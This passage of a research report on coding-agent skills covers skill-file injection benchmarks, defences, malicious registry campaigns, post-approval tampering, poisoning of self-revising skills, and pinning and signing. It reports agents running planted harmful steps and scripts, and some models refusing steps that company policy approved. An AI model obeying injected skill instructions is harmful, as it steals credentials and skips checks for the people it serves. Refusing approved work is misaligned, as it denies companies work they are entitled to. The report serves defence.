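Comparisons across a row are rough, because the single-run column covers 82 cases, the others cover 36 injections, and the subsets and judges differ. But most models did clearly worse when the attacker had several tries. Moving the instruction within the file affected the results a good deal, while changing the user's task had little effect. This helps attackers, because they control the file but can't know what the user will ask for.

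Haiku's low rates may overstate its resistance, since it also gets less done. In the benchmark's other half, it finished only 64.8% of the users' tasks when it had no extra policy, the lowest share of any model in the results, compared with 96.1% for Opus 4.5.

### Steps that are right in one company and wrong in another

SKILL-INJECT calls an instruction contextual, or dual-use, if it is legitimate in one skill and harmful in another. For example, an instruction to upload a build can be company policy, which an agent would be wrong to skip, but in another skill the same instruction can be a way to steal unreleased software.

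To measure how models handle them, the researchers added a policy to the agent's standing instructions. For the backup skill, one policy approved backups to that server. Another prohibited transfers to unapproved destinations and required them to be referred to the security officer. An agent that respects policy should carry out the step under the first and refuse it under the second. With no policy, the right answer is less clear, and the researchers warn against penalising agents too heavily for following the skill in that case.

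The next table shows how often each model carried out the planted step across 139 pairs of injection and task.

| Model | No policy | Policy forbids it | Policy permits it |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 64.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7% | 25.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6% | 45.3% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 42.4% | 68.3% |
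| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4% | 41.0% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.7% | 33.1% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% |

A model that followed policy perfectly would score 0% in the second column and 100% in the third. The largest gap between the two columns is 29.5 points, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, which still carried out forbidden steps 45.3% of the time. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 carried out forbidden steps much less often, but they also refused most of the steps the policy allowed. They were cautious about the skill in general and not especially good at telling a permitted upload from a forbidden one.

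Opus 4.5 followed the skill least often when the policy approved the step. In one run it finished the user's task, refused the approved setup script, and described the policy as malicious text made to look official. The researchers suspect the model became warier because the policy endorsed exactly what a suspicious skill requested. They tried other headings and closing lines, but these didn't reliably change the result. If a company writes "uploads to our build server are approved", its agents might therefore stop uploading.

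Rank alone can't settle these cases, because the model also needs facts about the company, such as who owns the server. A ranking puts the company's policy above the skill, but if the policy forbids transfers to unapproved destinations without listing which ones are approved, the model still has to decide whether this server is. If the company hasn't written a policy, the skill's step doesn't contradict any higher-ranked instruction.

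The Codex results may also understate how well a policy could work if it ranked above the skill. The researchers put the policy in Codex's AGENTS.md file, which He and colleagues rank at the same level as the body of an invoked skill. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, they put it in the system prompt.

### Scripts and descriptions

An attacker can also move the harmful part into a script and leave only a line in SKILL.md telling the agent to run it. In SKILL-INJECT, this raised the attack success rate from 53.8% to 71.8% for dual-use instructions and from 53.7% to 62.8% for obvious ones. The models often ran the script without reading it first, which progressive disclosure allows.

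When a policy forbade the planted step, an attacker who could also add one sentence to the skill's description raised the rate at which agents carried out the step by about 17 percentage points across three models. The researchers suggest that the sentence makes the step seem a normal part of the skill before the model considers the warning. Most harnesses put descriptions in the system prompt, so the attacker's sentence appears alongside the company's policy. In the October demonstration, the location made no difference, but that test involved a single skill and no opposing policy.

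### Rewording the attack and filtering the skill

In June 2026, Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*, reran the dual-use half of the benchmark with several defences. These are their results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code:

| Defence | Attack success | User's task finished |
| :- | -: | -: |
| None | 36.0% | 80.0% |
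| General security policy of 48 rules | 26.6% | 81.0% |
| Policy that names the exact attack | 23.0% | 83.0% |
| Second model filters skills as the agent reads them | 12.9% | 82.8% |
| Second model rewrites skills in advance | 7.2% | 87.0% |

The 36.0% baseline is close to the 32.4% in SKILL-INJECT's full results. This agreement is useful because SKILL-INJECT's running text gives 52% for the same model.

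No real defender could write the policy in the third row, because it requires knowing the attack beforehand, but it gives an idea of the most that a system prompt warning could achieve with this model. Even then, the agent attempted the forbidden action in nearly a quarter of cases. A model may therefore follow a skill even when its highest-ranked text contains the relevant prohibition, so identifying the harmful step isn't the only difficulty.

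In the last two rows, a second language model acts as a guardian, which reads each skill first and passes on a cleaned version. The guardian also reduced attack success for two other models in OpenCode, from 52.5% to 5.0% or less for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 12.2% to 2.9% for Nvidia's Nemotron. However, the share of tasks Nemotron finished dropped by five or six percentage points.

The guardian that works during a session receives each file without the user's task or the agent's plan, so it has little basis for telling the company's backup server from an attacker's. A guardian that removed every upload would do well on this test, because the study measures whether the agent finished the user's task, not whether a company's genuine procedure survived. The guardian that rewrote skills in advance deleted all 150 supporting documents and merged their content into the main files, and the presentation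 skill lost about half its text in the process. Shortening a release-check skill in this way could remove its scan even if no attacker were involved.

Fujinuma and colleagues also translated skills into Spanish and Japanese, and used a language model to search for new ways to present the same harmful instruction. In 50 rounds, the search produced three new methods. One added a separate skill whose description claimed that it applied to every task, so the agent would load it whatever the user asked.

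On a subset of 43 pairs, the original attacks succeeded 55.8% of the time, and the original and machine-found versions together succeeded 81.4% of the time. This exaggerates the increase, because the researchers chose these pairs for how well the machine-found versions worked on them. The translations are a fairer comparison. Adding both translations to the original attacks raised the rate from 55.8% to 69.8%, although some of this increase comes from giving the attacker more tries.

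Rewording also changed which guardian did better. Rewriting skills in advance gave the lower attack rate in the main test, but against all the versions together it let through 39.5%, compared with 18.6% for filtering during the session. The session filter was weakest when the agent requested all of a skill's documentation at once. Attacks succeeded in 11.5% of sessions with a single exchange between agent and guardian, and in 3% of sessions with three or more.

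### Security rules written as skills

Skills can also defend against attacks. *SkillShield* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used known attacks and recorded failures to write security skills, then put the skills' full text in the system prompt at the start of each session. It avoided progressive disclosure because a malicious first request could influence the model before it loaded the rules, or persuade it not to load them. The same weakness affects release-check, whose scan does nothing if the model never opens the skill.

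SkillShield was tested with six models on RedCode, a benchmark of harmful requests to coding agents. One skill covering all threats reduced the share of harmful actions that succeeded from 67.4% to 43.6%, while rules written for a single known kind of threat reduced it to 14.5%. The general skill did worse because it had to cover every threat in a limited amount of text, with less detail for each. The general skill also reduced the average severity score of malware that the agents wrote from 3.37 to 0.58 out of 10.

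With the protection in place, models declined an average of only 0.14% of 731 harmless programming tasks on safety grounds, though Wu and colleagues didn't test whether agents completed them. The protection against harmful actions weakened when the model was asked to play a character.

The harmful text in the RedCode tests came as a request, not in an installed file, so the results don't show whether SkillShield would stop a harmful skill. Wu and colleagues make no claim about injected files. The closest evidence comes from Fujinuma and colleagues, who tested a 48-rule policy that cut attack success by about a quarter. SkillShield's general skill cut it by about a third on its own benchmark.

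### Other harnesses and newer models

*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found higher rates than SKILL-INJECT. The researchers had six language models write a harmless-looking skill around each of 471 real shell commands that an attacker might use. Across 5,629 completed runs, Gemini CLI tried to run the harmful command about 96% of the time and Qwen Code between 71.6% and 74.0%. These rates may be higher partly because the whole skill was built around the command and presented it as required preparation, whereas SKILL-INJECT added a step to an existing skill.

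The agents explicitly recognised a safety problem in only 1.99% of runs. When an attack failed, the agent had usually overlooked the command or mentioned it without running it. Qwen Code sometimes declined a command because it was unrelated to the task. This seems useful and may help explain why Qwen carried out 38.5% of the data-theft commands while Gemini carried out 95.5%. However, the three models that judged the runs agreed with each other about Qwen's runs no more than chance would predict, so Qwen's figures are less certain than their narrow range would imply.

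Attackers can also refine a harmful skill automatically. *SkillJect* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used this method to get four models to run a planted script in 80.7% of tests on average, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only about 29% of a smaller set. GPT-5.2 was among the more resistant models in SKILL-INJECT, yet *SkillSecurer* (2026) cites a later attack that succeeded against it in 89% of 25 tasks taken from that benchmark. A model that resists attacks with fixed wording may still fail when the attacker adapts the wording.

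Published SKILL-INJECT results don't seem to cover models released since mid-2026. In *SkillLifeBench*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested some of these models on a related problem. They altered a skill's code, version or settings, and let the agent inspect and reload its skills while it worked. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all 60 tasks but also achieved the attacker's goal in two of them. Claude Sonnet 5 finished 55 and achieved the attacker's goal in two of those. The older Sonnet 4.6 finished 51 and achieved the attacker's goal in 17 of those.

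This suggests that newer models can be much better at noticing a tampered skill when they have the means to check it. GPT-6 Luna's joint score, for finishing the task without serving the attacker, was only 31.7% because it left many tasks unfinished. None of the tasks it completed served the attacker. The test doesn't show whether any of these models would obey a harmful step in the skill the user meant to run.

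Results for web pages and other outside content can't fill that gap. In the figures that Schneier on Security quotes, attackers defeated Sonnet 5 within 15 attempts only 5.9% of the time, but those attacks didn't come through skills. In Gray Swan's test, 4.7% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5, an older model, but it carried out 15.9% of SKILL-INJECT's obvious injections. The two tests used different attacks, so the skill format may explain only part of the difference.

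### Text that a reviewer can't see

A person who reads all of SKILL.md may still miss some of what the model receives. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, includes invisible characters. A text editor may show a whole sentence written in them as blank space or nothing at all. If the harness passes the file on unchanged, the model receives the hidden sentence, and some models can read it. The SKILL-INJECT paper cites a 2024 attack on Microsoft Copilot in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger used this technique to extract personal data.

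Comments create a similar gap. The release-check file at the start has a comment that labels the skill body. A web page that shows the file as formatted text would omit the comment, but it is still in the raw file that a model reads. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched public skills for instructions hidden in invisible characters and in comments.

Hiding text helps an attacker get past a reviewer, but it doesn't necessarily make the model more obedient. Fujinuma and colleagues included concealed messages among the attacks they tested and found no increase in success. Hidden text is also easier to defend against than dual-use instructions, because software can find invisible characters without judging what they mean. A review tool can display them, and a harness can remove them before the model reads the file. Some languages and emoji need invisible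 joining characters, so the tool has to allow those. To catch hidden comments, reviewers should read the raw file instead of the formatted page.

### Harmful skills in real registries

Published shares of bad skills in a registry range from under 1% to more than a quarter, mostly because the studies differ in what they counted and where.

Koi, a security firm, reported early in 2026 that 341 of the 2,857 skills on ClawHub were malicious. It attributed most of them to a campaign it named ClawHavoc, whose skills called for installing malware disguised as a prerequisite. Another security firm, Snyk, audited 3,984 skills from ClawHub and from the most popular entries on skills.sh. Its *Technical Report* (2026) confirms 76 malicious ones. By June, *MalSkillBench* (2026) had collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub repositories.

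Other studies looked beyond ClawHub. Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 on skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that index skills from public code repositories. A month earlier, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had examined the same sites in *Agent Skills in the Wild* and found at least one "vulnerability" in 26.1% of 31,132 skills. They had collected 42,447 but removed duplicates, very short files and others they couldn't use.

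| Source | Count | What the count covers |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Koi | 341 of 2,857 (11.9%) | Skills on ClawHub that Koi judged malicious |
| Snyk's *Technical Report* | 76 of 3,984 (1.9%) | Malicious skills that staff confirmed by hand |
| *MalSkillBench* | 703 | Malicious ClawHub skills collected for a benchmark |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) | Skills that misbehaved in a test and then failed a manual review |
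| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 8,126 of 31,132 (26.1%) | Skills with a malicious, careless or merely risky pattern |

Much of the confusion comes from the last row. A vulnerable skill contains something that could lead to harm, while a malicious skill is one whose author intends harm. *Agent Skills in the Wild* uses "vulnerability" for both, and also for habits such as leaving a software dependency's version open or requesting unnecessary permissions. Its detector couldn't reliably distinguish these. It flagged 67.4% of security tools in one sample, partly because they legitimately do what an attacker does. It might well flag release-check, whose script searches files for passwords.

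Later papers don't always keep this distinction. Fujinuma and colleagues cite the 26.1% as the share of marketplace skills with an "exploitable" vulnerability, which is a stronger claim than the original study made. *Agent Skills in the Wild* reports a narrower category, patterns that strongly suggest malice or an immediate danger, which covered 5.2% of skills. The study that ran suspicious skills confirmed malice in 0.16% of the skills on the same two sites.

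In that study, researchers searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and found them in 4,287. They ran each of these in a container with fake passwords and keys as bait, and 762 did something suspicious. Two reviewers examined those 762 and confirmed that 157 were malicious. This procedure produces few false positives, but it can miss malicious skills. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and they limited each test to 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer before acting could appear harmless.

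Snyk's 76 is also a minimum. Its staff didn't have time to check every skill their scanner flagged, and *Technical Report* warns that the number would be out of date by publication. This probably explains part of the gap between Snyk's figure and Koi's for much the same registry. Snyk's audit also found that 13.4% of skills had a critical security flaw, a broader measure that Yang and colleagues cite. That percentage measures something different from Koi's 11.9%, though the two numbers are close.

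Campaigns also distort percentages, because one attacker can upload the same skill many times. Snyk counted copies under different names or authors separately. A single actor accounted for 54.1% of the 157 malicious skills in Liu, Chen and colleagues' study. *MalSkillBench* attributes its 703 malicious skills to a few large campaigns but doesn't say what share of ClawHub those skills made up. The malicious share of a registry can therefore rise from near zero to more than 10% within days, then fall back once its operators delete one campaign's skills.

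Some harmful skills get past registries that screen uploads. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 620 skills across seven registries, and reviewers confirmed 400 of them as malicious. Of those 400, 262 were previously unreported skills on three registries that advertise security checks, including ClawHub. These counts do not include skills that were harmless at the time and changed later.

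A malicious skill in a registry does no harm until someone installs it and an agent acts on it. When Jia and colleagues ran malicious skills from public sources on four agents, the models refused or ignored most of the harmful instructions, so crude attacks on the model's judgement may fail more often than the benchmarks suggest. But *MalSkillBench* reports that most of the malicious skills from ClawHub are familiar software attacks packaged as skills, such as password theft, which only need the agent to run their code. Only a few try to change the agent's instructions in a deeper way, including two that redefine what the agent is and what it should pursue.

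## What happens when a skill changes after approval?

The company's security team approved release-check after reading its contents as they were at the time. But harnesses mostly attach trust to something that stays the same when the contents change. OpenClaw's allowlist matches a skill's name. According to Anthropic, a project skill in Claude Code can pre-approve tools for its own use once the user has accepted the trust dialog for the folder. Accepting that dialog doesn't approve any particular version of the skill.

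A skill can pass a careful review and still be different when an agent runs it, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The publisher can release an update, a web page the skill depends on can change, someone else can take over the skill's name, or a program on the user's machine can edit the file.

### Updates from the publisher

Most updates are harmless, and many fix faults. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a clean skill, letting it gain users and a reputation, and then changing it. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign that worked this way. The attacker copied the skills that come with Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a similar name.

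| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| :- | :- |
| 2 July | The attacker copied Paperclip's source code to a look-alike organisation on GitHub |
| 5 July | The first installs appeared on skills.sh, with the skills still identical to the originals |
| 11 July | The attacker added a harmful setup document in seven places, and the skills reached eighth place on the trending list |
| 2 August | Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report |

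The setup document led agents to download a program that searched for passwords and keys and collected them, checking 127 locations on a Mac or Unix machine. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, and an agent opened the setup document only when it needed to install or start Paperclip.

By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the group of skills. Zenity stresses that these aren't unique users and that it doesn't know how many people were affected. Several skills had close to 300,000 installs each, which would fit people installing the whole set at once, so the number of separate installations may be much nearer to 300,000. After an install, the agent still had to open the setup document and run the command, or trigger the malware in another way the attacker had prepared, before anything could be stolen.

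The skills were clean for only six days after they were listed, so most of those installs probably came after the change, when the skills were already harmful. The clean period gave the attacker listings that kept their names, install counts and rankings when their contents changed.

Removing the listing didn't repair machines that already had the skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports Zenity's warning that users must delete their installed copies themselves.

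### Instructions fetched at run time

A skill can also change without any edit to its files. If its instructions send the agent to a web page, anyone who controls that page can change part of the skill.

The security firm AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a skill that offered to build a landing page using Stitch, Google's design tool. AIR wrote the skill so that the agent would treat the tool's online documentation as authoritative, install anything missing and not bother the user with the details. The documentation link led to a domain AIR owned. According to the German blog post *Fake-Skill umgeht Scanner*, the domain at first sent visitors to the genuine Stitch documentation. AIR replaced the page once the skill had spread.

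Hoppe (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* that every instruction in the file would make sense in an honest guide to a new tool. Only the address was wrong, and a reviewer would have to know where Google hosts Stitch to notice. Scanners from Cisco and Nvidia, and those built into skills.sh, passed the skill because they examined the submitted package but not the page it depended on. Following the link wouldn't have helped at the time because it still led to genuine documentation.

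To benefit from an existing project's reputation, AIR also submitted the skill to a marketplace repository with about 36,000 GitHub stars, where it was accepted a few days later. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AIR then promoted the skill with an Instagram ad.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. *Fake-Skill umgeht Scanner* found no independent confirmation of that number, and AIR benefits from large numbers because it sells security products for agents. Hoppe could retrace the submission, its review and the skill file on GitHub, where the file was still online on 23 September. The replaced page collected only the user's email address. AIR's later *Plugin4Shell* says the firm "seized control" of the agents, which the access would have allowed but the demonstration didn't do. The skill file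 shows how the weakness works, regardless of how many agents the skill reached.

Some skills in ordinary use have a similar design. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), the full report of Snyk's audit, counts skills that rely on outside addresses that can control the agent at run time.

| Group of skills | Share with such a dependency |
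| :- | -: |
| All of ClawHub | 2.9% |
| The 100 most used on skills.sh | 2.0% |
| Confirmed malicious | 21% |

The pattern is much more common among confirmed malicious skills (21% of 76, or about 16) than across ClawHub as a whole (2.9%, or more than a hundred skills), but most skills with such a dependency aren't known to be harmful. The audit's main example is a skill for Moltbook, a social network for agents. It runs every few hours without supervision, checks the site for a new version and replaces its own files with whatever the site provides. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that this would let Moltbook's operator redirect the agents of all 1.5 million users.

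Newer scanners have the same limitation by design. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model to judge a skill's whole package, including its scripts and settings, before the skill runs. Behaviour that appears only at run time is explicitly outside the paper's scope.

Snyk's researchers advise authors to make skills self-contained and leave updates to the marketplace. Release-check already follows this advice with its release policy, which is a file in the skill's own folder. If step 3 sent the agent to a page on the company wiki instead, anyone who could edit that page could exempt major versions from the scan without changing any file in the approved skill. However, a local copy goes out of date, which matters more for a design tool that changes monthly than for a release policy.

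### Names that change hands

Many registry listings identify a GitHub repository by its owner's name and the repository's name. If the owner renames or deletes the account, someone else may be able to register the old name and create a repository with the same name. The unchanged listing then leads to a stranger's files. An owner can also transfer a skill deliberately, or an attacker can take over the owner's account.

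Suppose Harrow did open a registry account and published its skill as @harrow/release-check. Two years later it rebrands and gives up the name harrow. Its setup script still contains the old reference, so each new employee's machine requests @harrow/release-check. If the registry lets someone else register harrow, that person can supply the company's release procedure.

AIR says it found 925 skills in active use whose maintainers had lost control of their repositories, a problem it calls SkillJacking, and that 134,000 agents were affected. In the summary in its September post, AIR doesn't explain who had taken over the repositories or how it counted the agents, so these figures call for the same caution as the 26,000.

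Registries can prevent much of this by never reissuing a name. They can also give each account a permanent number and link installed skills to that number, so a new owner of the old name counts as a different publisher. Deliberate transfers need another rule, because an account's number may not change when a company sells the account. A harness could treat any announced transfer as a new skill and ask for approval again.

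### Edits on the user's machine

An installed skill is a set of ordinary text files that many programs can write to. A package's installation script could rewrite release-check, and so could a tool that syncs folders between computers, or the agent itself when it follows an instruction from a web page.

Claude Code applies skill edits during the session, without a restart, so authors can correct a line and try it again immediately. According to Anthropic, it does the same when skills are added to or removed from the user's personal skills folder, the project's skills folder, or the skills folder of any directory the user adds.

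It also means an edit can take effect minutes after it is made. Suppose an engineer with a personal copy of release-check starts work at 10:00. At 10:20 the agent builds the cloned project, and a script in the project deletes the scan from the engineer's copy. At 10:40 the engineer asks to publish version 2.4, and Claude loads the edited file.

If Claude had already used the skill at 10:10, however, the old steps stay in the context window until someone invokes the skill again. Claude Code adds a skill's body to the conversation as one message and doesn't reread the file on later turns. But Claude runs the bundled script, scan-secrets.sh, from the disk, so a change to the script applies the next time it runs, even if the instructions in the conversation are old.

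The security company Profero advised users to watch for changes to skill folders, assuming that hours or days would pass between an attacker's edit and its use. *AI Loading Unsigned Markdown Is a Context-Trust Defect*, from flyingpenguin, replies that the delay can be zero. An attacker who also broadens the skill's description can get the model to choose the skill without any user action. Monitoring can still show what happened, but it may be too late to stop a release.

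Claude Code's sandbox restricts what shell commands can change, and it blocks them from writing to the harness's settings files. The same flyingpenguin post objects that skill files have no such protection, although they too can grant access to tools and run commands. It adds that the agent's built-in editing tools work outside the sandbox in any case.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

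A ban on agents editing skills would also remove a feature that users want. Anthropic ships Claude Code with a skill that works out how to start a project's software, then saves the method as a new skill in the repository for later sessions. Research systems go further and continually revise their skills from records of earlier work. If some of that work came from an attacker, the agent may itself write the attacker's step into a skill.

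Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the release-check case in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*. They tested SkillClaw, which collects task records from many users and has a language model revise shared skills based on what seems to have worked. The attacker can contribute records but can't edit the skill. In the attacker's records, an unwanted step appears to help complete the task, which may lead the model to recommend it to everyone.

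The researchers used a spreadsheet skill and gave the model 30 records at a time, three of them from the attacker. They tried four kinds of harm: sending out credentials, deleting source files, switching to an untrusted package source and turning off security checks. They ran 25 trials of each kind on each of six models, and the unwanted step entered the skill in 546 of 600 trials (91.0%). With Trace2Skill, a system that analyses each record separately before merging the lessons, the step entered the skill in 369 of 600 trials (61.5%).

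One record from the attacker was much less effective than three, because an odd step that appears only once looks like an accident. Even when only three of 100 records came from the attacker, the step still entered the skill in 22 of 25 trials.

These results measure what the models wrote. The researchers used harmless placeholders and never ran the resulting skills, so the 91.0% isn't a rate of successful theft or skipped checks. They also turned off two optional quality checks in SkillClaw that might have caught some of the changes, though those checks assess whether a record or new skill is good, not who supplied it. *SkillPoison* (2026) develops an attack for this situation, using experiences that succeeded and passed verification.

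Harmful code can also spread from one skill to another. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that keep a library of small programs. For each task, the agent looks up the most similar programs, then either reuses one or writes a new one and stores it. The attacker places a few harmful programs in the library, with text around the code that encourages copying. An agent that reads one of these programs while writing its own can copy the harmful code without ever running it.

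Six models worked on 153 software tasks. The agent added a new harmful program to the library in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest rate, which fell to 11.1% when the researchers left out the text that encouraged copying. By the end, the libraries held 4.9 to 9.0 times as many harmful programs as the attacker had planted.

The researchers then removed the planted programs. Three of the six models kept producing harmful ones because the agents' own copies were still in the library. In the last of five rounds, Qwen3 added another harmful program in 68% of tasks. Deleting the attacker's submission therefore doesn't always end the attack, and a list of banned names won't match copies that the agent has renamed.

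A fixed warning in the system prompt reduced the rate to 6.7% or less without a significant loss in completed tasks. Because this works only if the model follows the warning, Wu, Shi and colleagues pair it with a gate that quarantines skills and checks signatures. Their study covers executable programs and explicitly excludes SKILL.md files, so its percentages don't apply to skills like release-check. The weakness may still carry over, since an agent that bases a new SKILL.md on an old one could also copy a bad step.

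For a company, the simplest arrangement is to let agents write drafts in a folder the harness doesn't load. A person reads each draft and moves the good ones into the live skills folder. This loses some of the speed that makes self-revising skills attractive, so it suits release procedures better than a personal collection of shortcuts.

### Pinning release-check

Pinning ties approval to a skill's contents, commonly with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. The same file always produces the same code, and any change produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

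When the security team approves release-check, it records a hash for each of the three files. Some time later, someone changes the end of step 2 in SKILL.md:

```
Approved:  and keys. Stop if it finds any.
Now:       and keys. List any it finds.
```

The scan still runs, but the agent no longer has to stop when it finds a password. A quick reader might take the new line for an improvement in style. Before loading the skill, the harness recomputes the hashes and compares them with the record. The values here are invented and shortened.

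| File | Approved hash | Hash now | Result |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| SKILL.md | 4be1…90c7 | a83d…17f2 | Changed |
| scripts/scan-secrets.sh | d07a…3f52 | d07a…3f52 | Same |
| references/release-policy.md | 61c8…be1d | 61c8…be1d | Same |

The mismatch proves that SKILL.md has changed. It doesn't show who changed it or whether the change is harmful, so someone has to decide. For a mandatory skill, the harness should proceed like this:

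1. It refuses to load the changed file.
2. If it has a saved copy of the approved version, it uses that. Otherwise it stops the release and names the file that changed.
3. It shows the old and new lines to the security team.
4. If the team accepts the change, it records the new hash. If not, it restores the old file.

Showing the two lines is important because an engineer who sees only "release-check has changed" can't judge the change, and one with a deadline will probably click through the message. For a personal checklist, a notice with the changed line would be enough, and the harness could load the new version straight away.

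For the check to work, the harness has to look for added files as well as changed ones, since Zenity's attacker put the harmful command in a separate document. It has to load exactly the bytes it checked, or another program could change the file between the check and the load. It has to check scan-secrets.sh each time the script runs because, as with live reloading, a change made mid-session could otherwise take effect unchecked. The record of hashes must be somewhere the agent can't write, because anyone who can edit both the skill and the record can update the hashes to match the altered skill.

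Hashes also produce false alarms. Git can convert the line endings in a text file when someone copies a repository to a Windows machine, which changes the hash even though the words are the same. And hashes don't cover anything the skill fetches. AIR's Stitch skill would have passed this check both before and after AIR replaced the web page. If scan-secrets.sh downloads the latest version of a scanning tool, the script's hash stays the same even when the tool changes.

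### Pins that agents didn't check

Plugins for coding agents often come from Git repositories, and a marketplace can pin a plugin to one commit, a saved state of the repository identified by a hash. In May 2026, AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore deliver different code while the pin looked intact. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

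Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains why careful users were also exposed. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so when a marketplace moved a plugin's pin to a newer commit, the substituted code could reach existing installations without a click.

| Harness | Response by mid-September 2026 |
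| :- | :- |
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix released |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, since Google has retired the product |

GitHub responded that its own site blocks the misleading names the Copilot variant depends on. The researchers object that Copilot also accepts plugins from repositories hosted elsewhere, according to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. Google directs Gemini CLI users to a newer product, Antigravity.

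AIR reports working attacks on all four products but no victims. Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their software in response, which gives this finding outside support that AIR's count of 26,000 agents lacks. The agents were missing a small check after download, comparing the commit they received with the one the marketplace approved. A harness that hashed the files before loading them would also have caught the substitution.

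### Safeguards compared

Pinning is one of several ways to control changes, and each works against some routes better than others.

| Safeguard | Publisher's update | Remote page | New owner | Edit on the machine |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Lockfile with hashes | Keeps the approved version | No help | Keeps the approved version | Detects it if checked at loading |
| Author's signature | No help | No help | Detects it unless the key changes hands too | Detects it if checked at loading |
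| Read-only folder | Delays it until an administrator acts | No help | Delays it until an administrator acts | Blocks ordinary programs |
| Waiting period | Gives others time to raise an alarm | No help | Gives others time to raise an alarm | No help |
| Renewed consent | Helps if permissions change | No help | Helps if permissions change | Helps if permissions change |

None of them covers a remote page. To cover one, the company has to copy the page into the skill or use permissions to limit what the agent can do with text it fetches.

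A lockfile lists every installed package with its exact version and, ideally, a hash of its contents. It lets a company give all its engineers the same skills and see in one place when something changes. A lockfile that records only names and version numbers is much weaker, since a publisher or a new owner may be able to put different contents under the same number. Pinning skills adds maintenance work, because they don't receive fixes until someone reviews and accepts them, and a team with fifty skills may start accepting updates unread.

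An author signs a skill with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly those contents. The common objection is that this establishes who wrote a file, not whether it is safe. flyingpenguin calls a skill from a bad author "bad and signed". In the Zenity case, the attacker controlled the look-alike account from the beginning and could have signed every version, including the harmful one.

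The objection holds for hostile authors, but in many of the changes described here, someone or something else replaces the author's copy. A stranger who takes over the name harrow doesn't have Harrow's private key, and neither does a build script that deletes a line from release-check or an agent that writes its own version. In all three cases the signature check fails, provided the harness has stored which key to expect and rejects unsigned copies. If it accepts any valid signature, the stranger can sign with a new key.

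A signature can show approval as well as authorship, depending on who signs. If Harrow's security team signs the list of hashes after its review, a valid signature shows that the team approved these exact contents. The team can then release a new version without sending new hashes to every machine, since each machine already has the public key. Old signatures stay valid, though, so someone could put back an earlier version with a known fault. To prevent this, the harness needs to record the newest version it has accepted and reject anything older.

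A read-only folder prevents changes that a hash would only detect. If the company's skills sit in a folder that only an administrator can write to, an agent with an ordinary user's permissions can't edit them, even if a web page has instructed it to. The operating system enforces this without needing any special support for skills. However, an administrator has to install every update, so this approach is unsuitable for skills that engineers revise every day.

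With a waiting period, a harness ignores a new version until it has been public for some time, such as three days, so that other people can find problems first. In Zenity's case, the attacker also uploaded two harmful packages to PyPI, the public index of Python code, and other people detected one in under two hours and the other within one hour. A three-day wait would have avoided both packages, but not the harmful skills, which stayed up for 22 days. The wait must also restart with each change, because one counted from the first listing on 5 July would have ended before the attacker altered the skills on 11 July. A waiting period also delays urgent security fixes, unless someone can make an exception.

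Renewed consent means asking the user again when a skill's permissions grow. If the next version of release-check-pro pre-approved a new tool or needed a new password, the harness would show the addition and hold the update until the user agreed. This produces fewer prompts than asking about every edit, so people are more likely to read them. But it misses anything a skill doesn't declare, and changing "Stop if it finds any" to "List any it finds" requires no new permission. Any change to the contents of a skill like release-check should therefore require approval, while for a skill that formats slides it is probably enough to ask when its permissions grow.

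## How does untrusted text gain a trusted position?

Suppose the model behind the engineer's agent follows the instruction hierarchy perfectly. It reads the web page's instruction to skip the scan for secrets and ignores it because it is tool output. But the agent then hands the release to a subagent and writes it a brief that includes the page's advice along with everything else the agent learned about publishing. The harness opens a new context window for the subagent and presents the brief as a user message. The subagent also follows the hierarchy perfectly, so it treats the advice as a user instruction and skips the scan.

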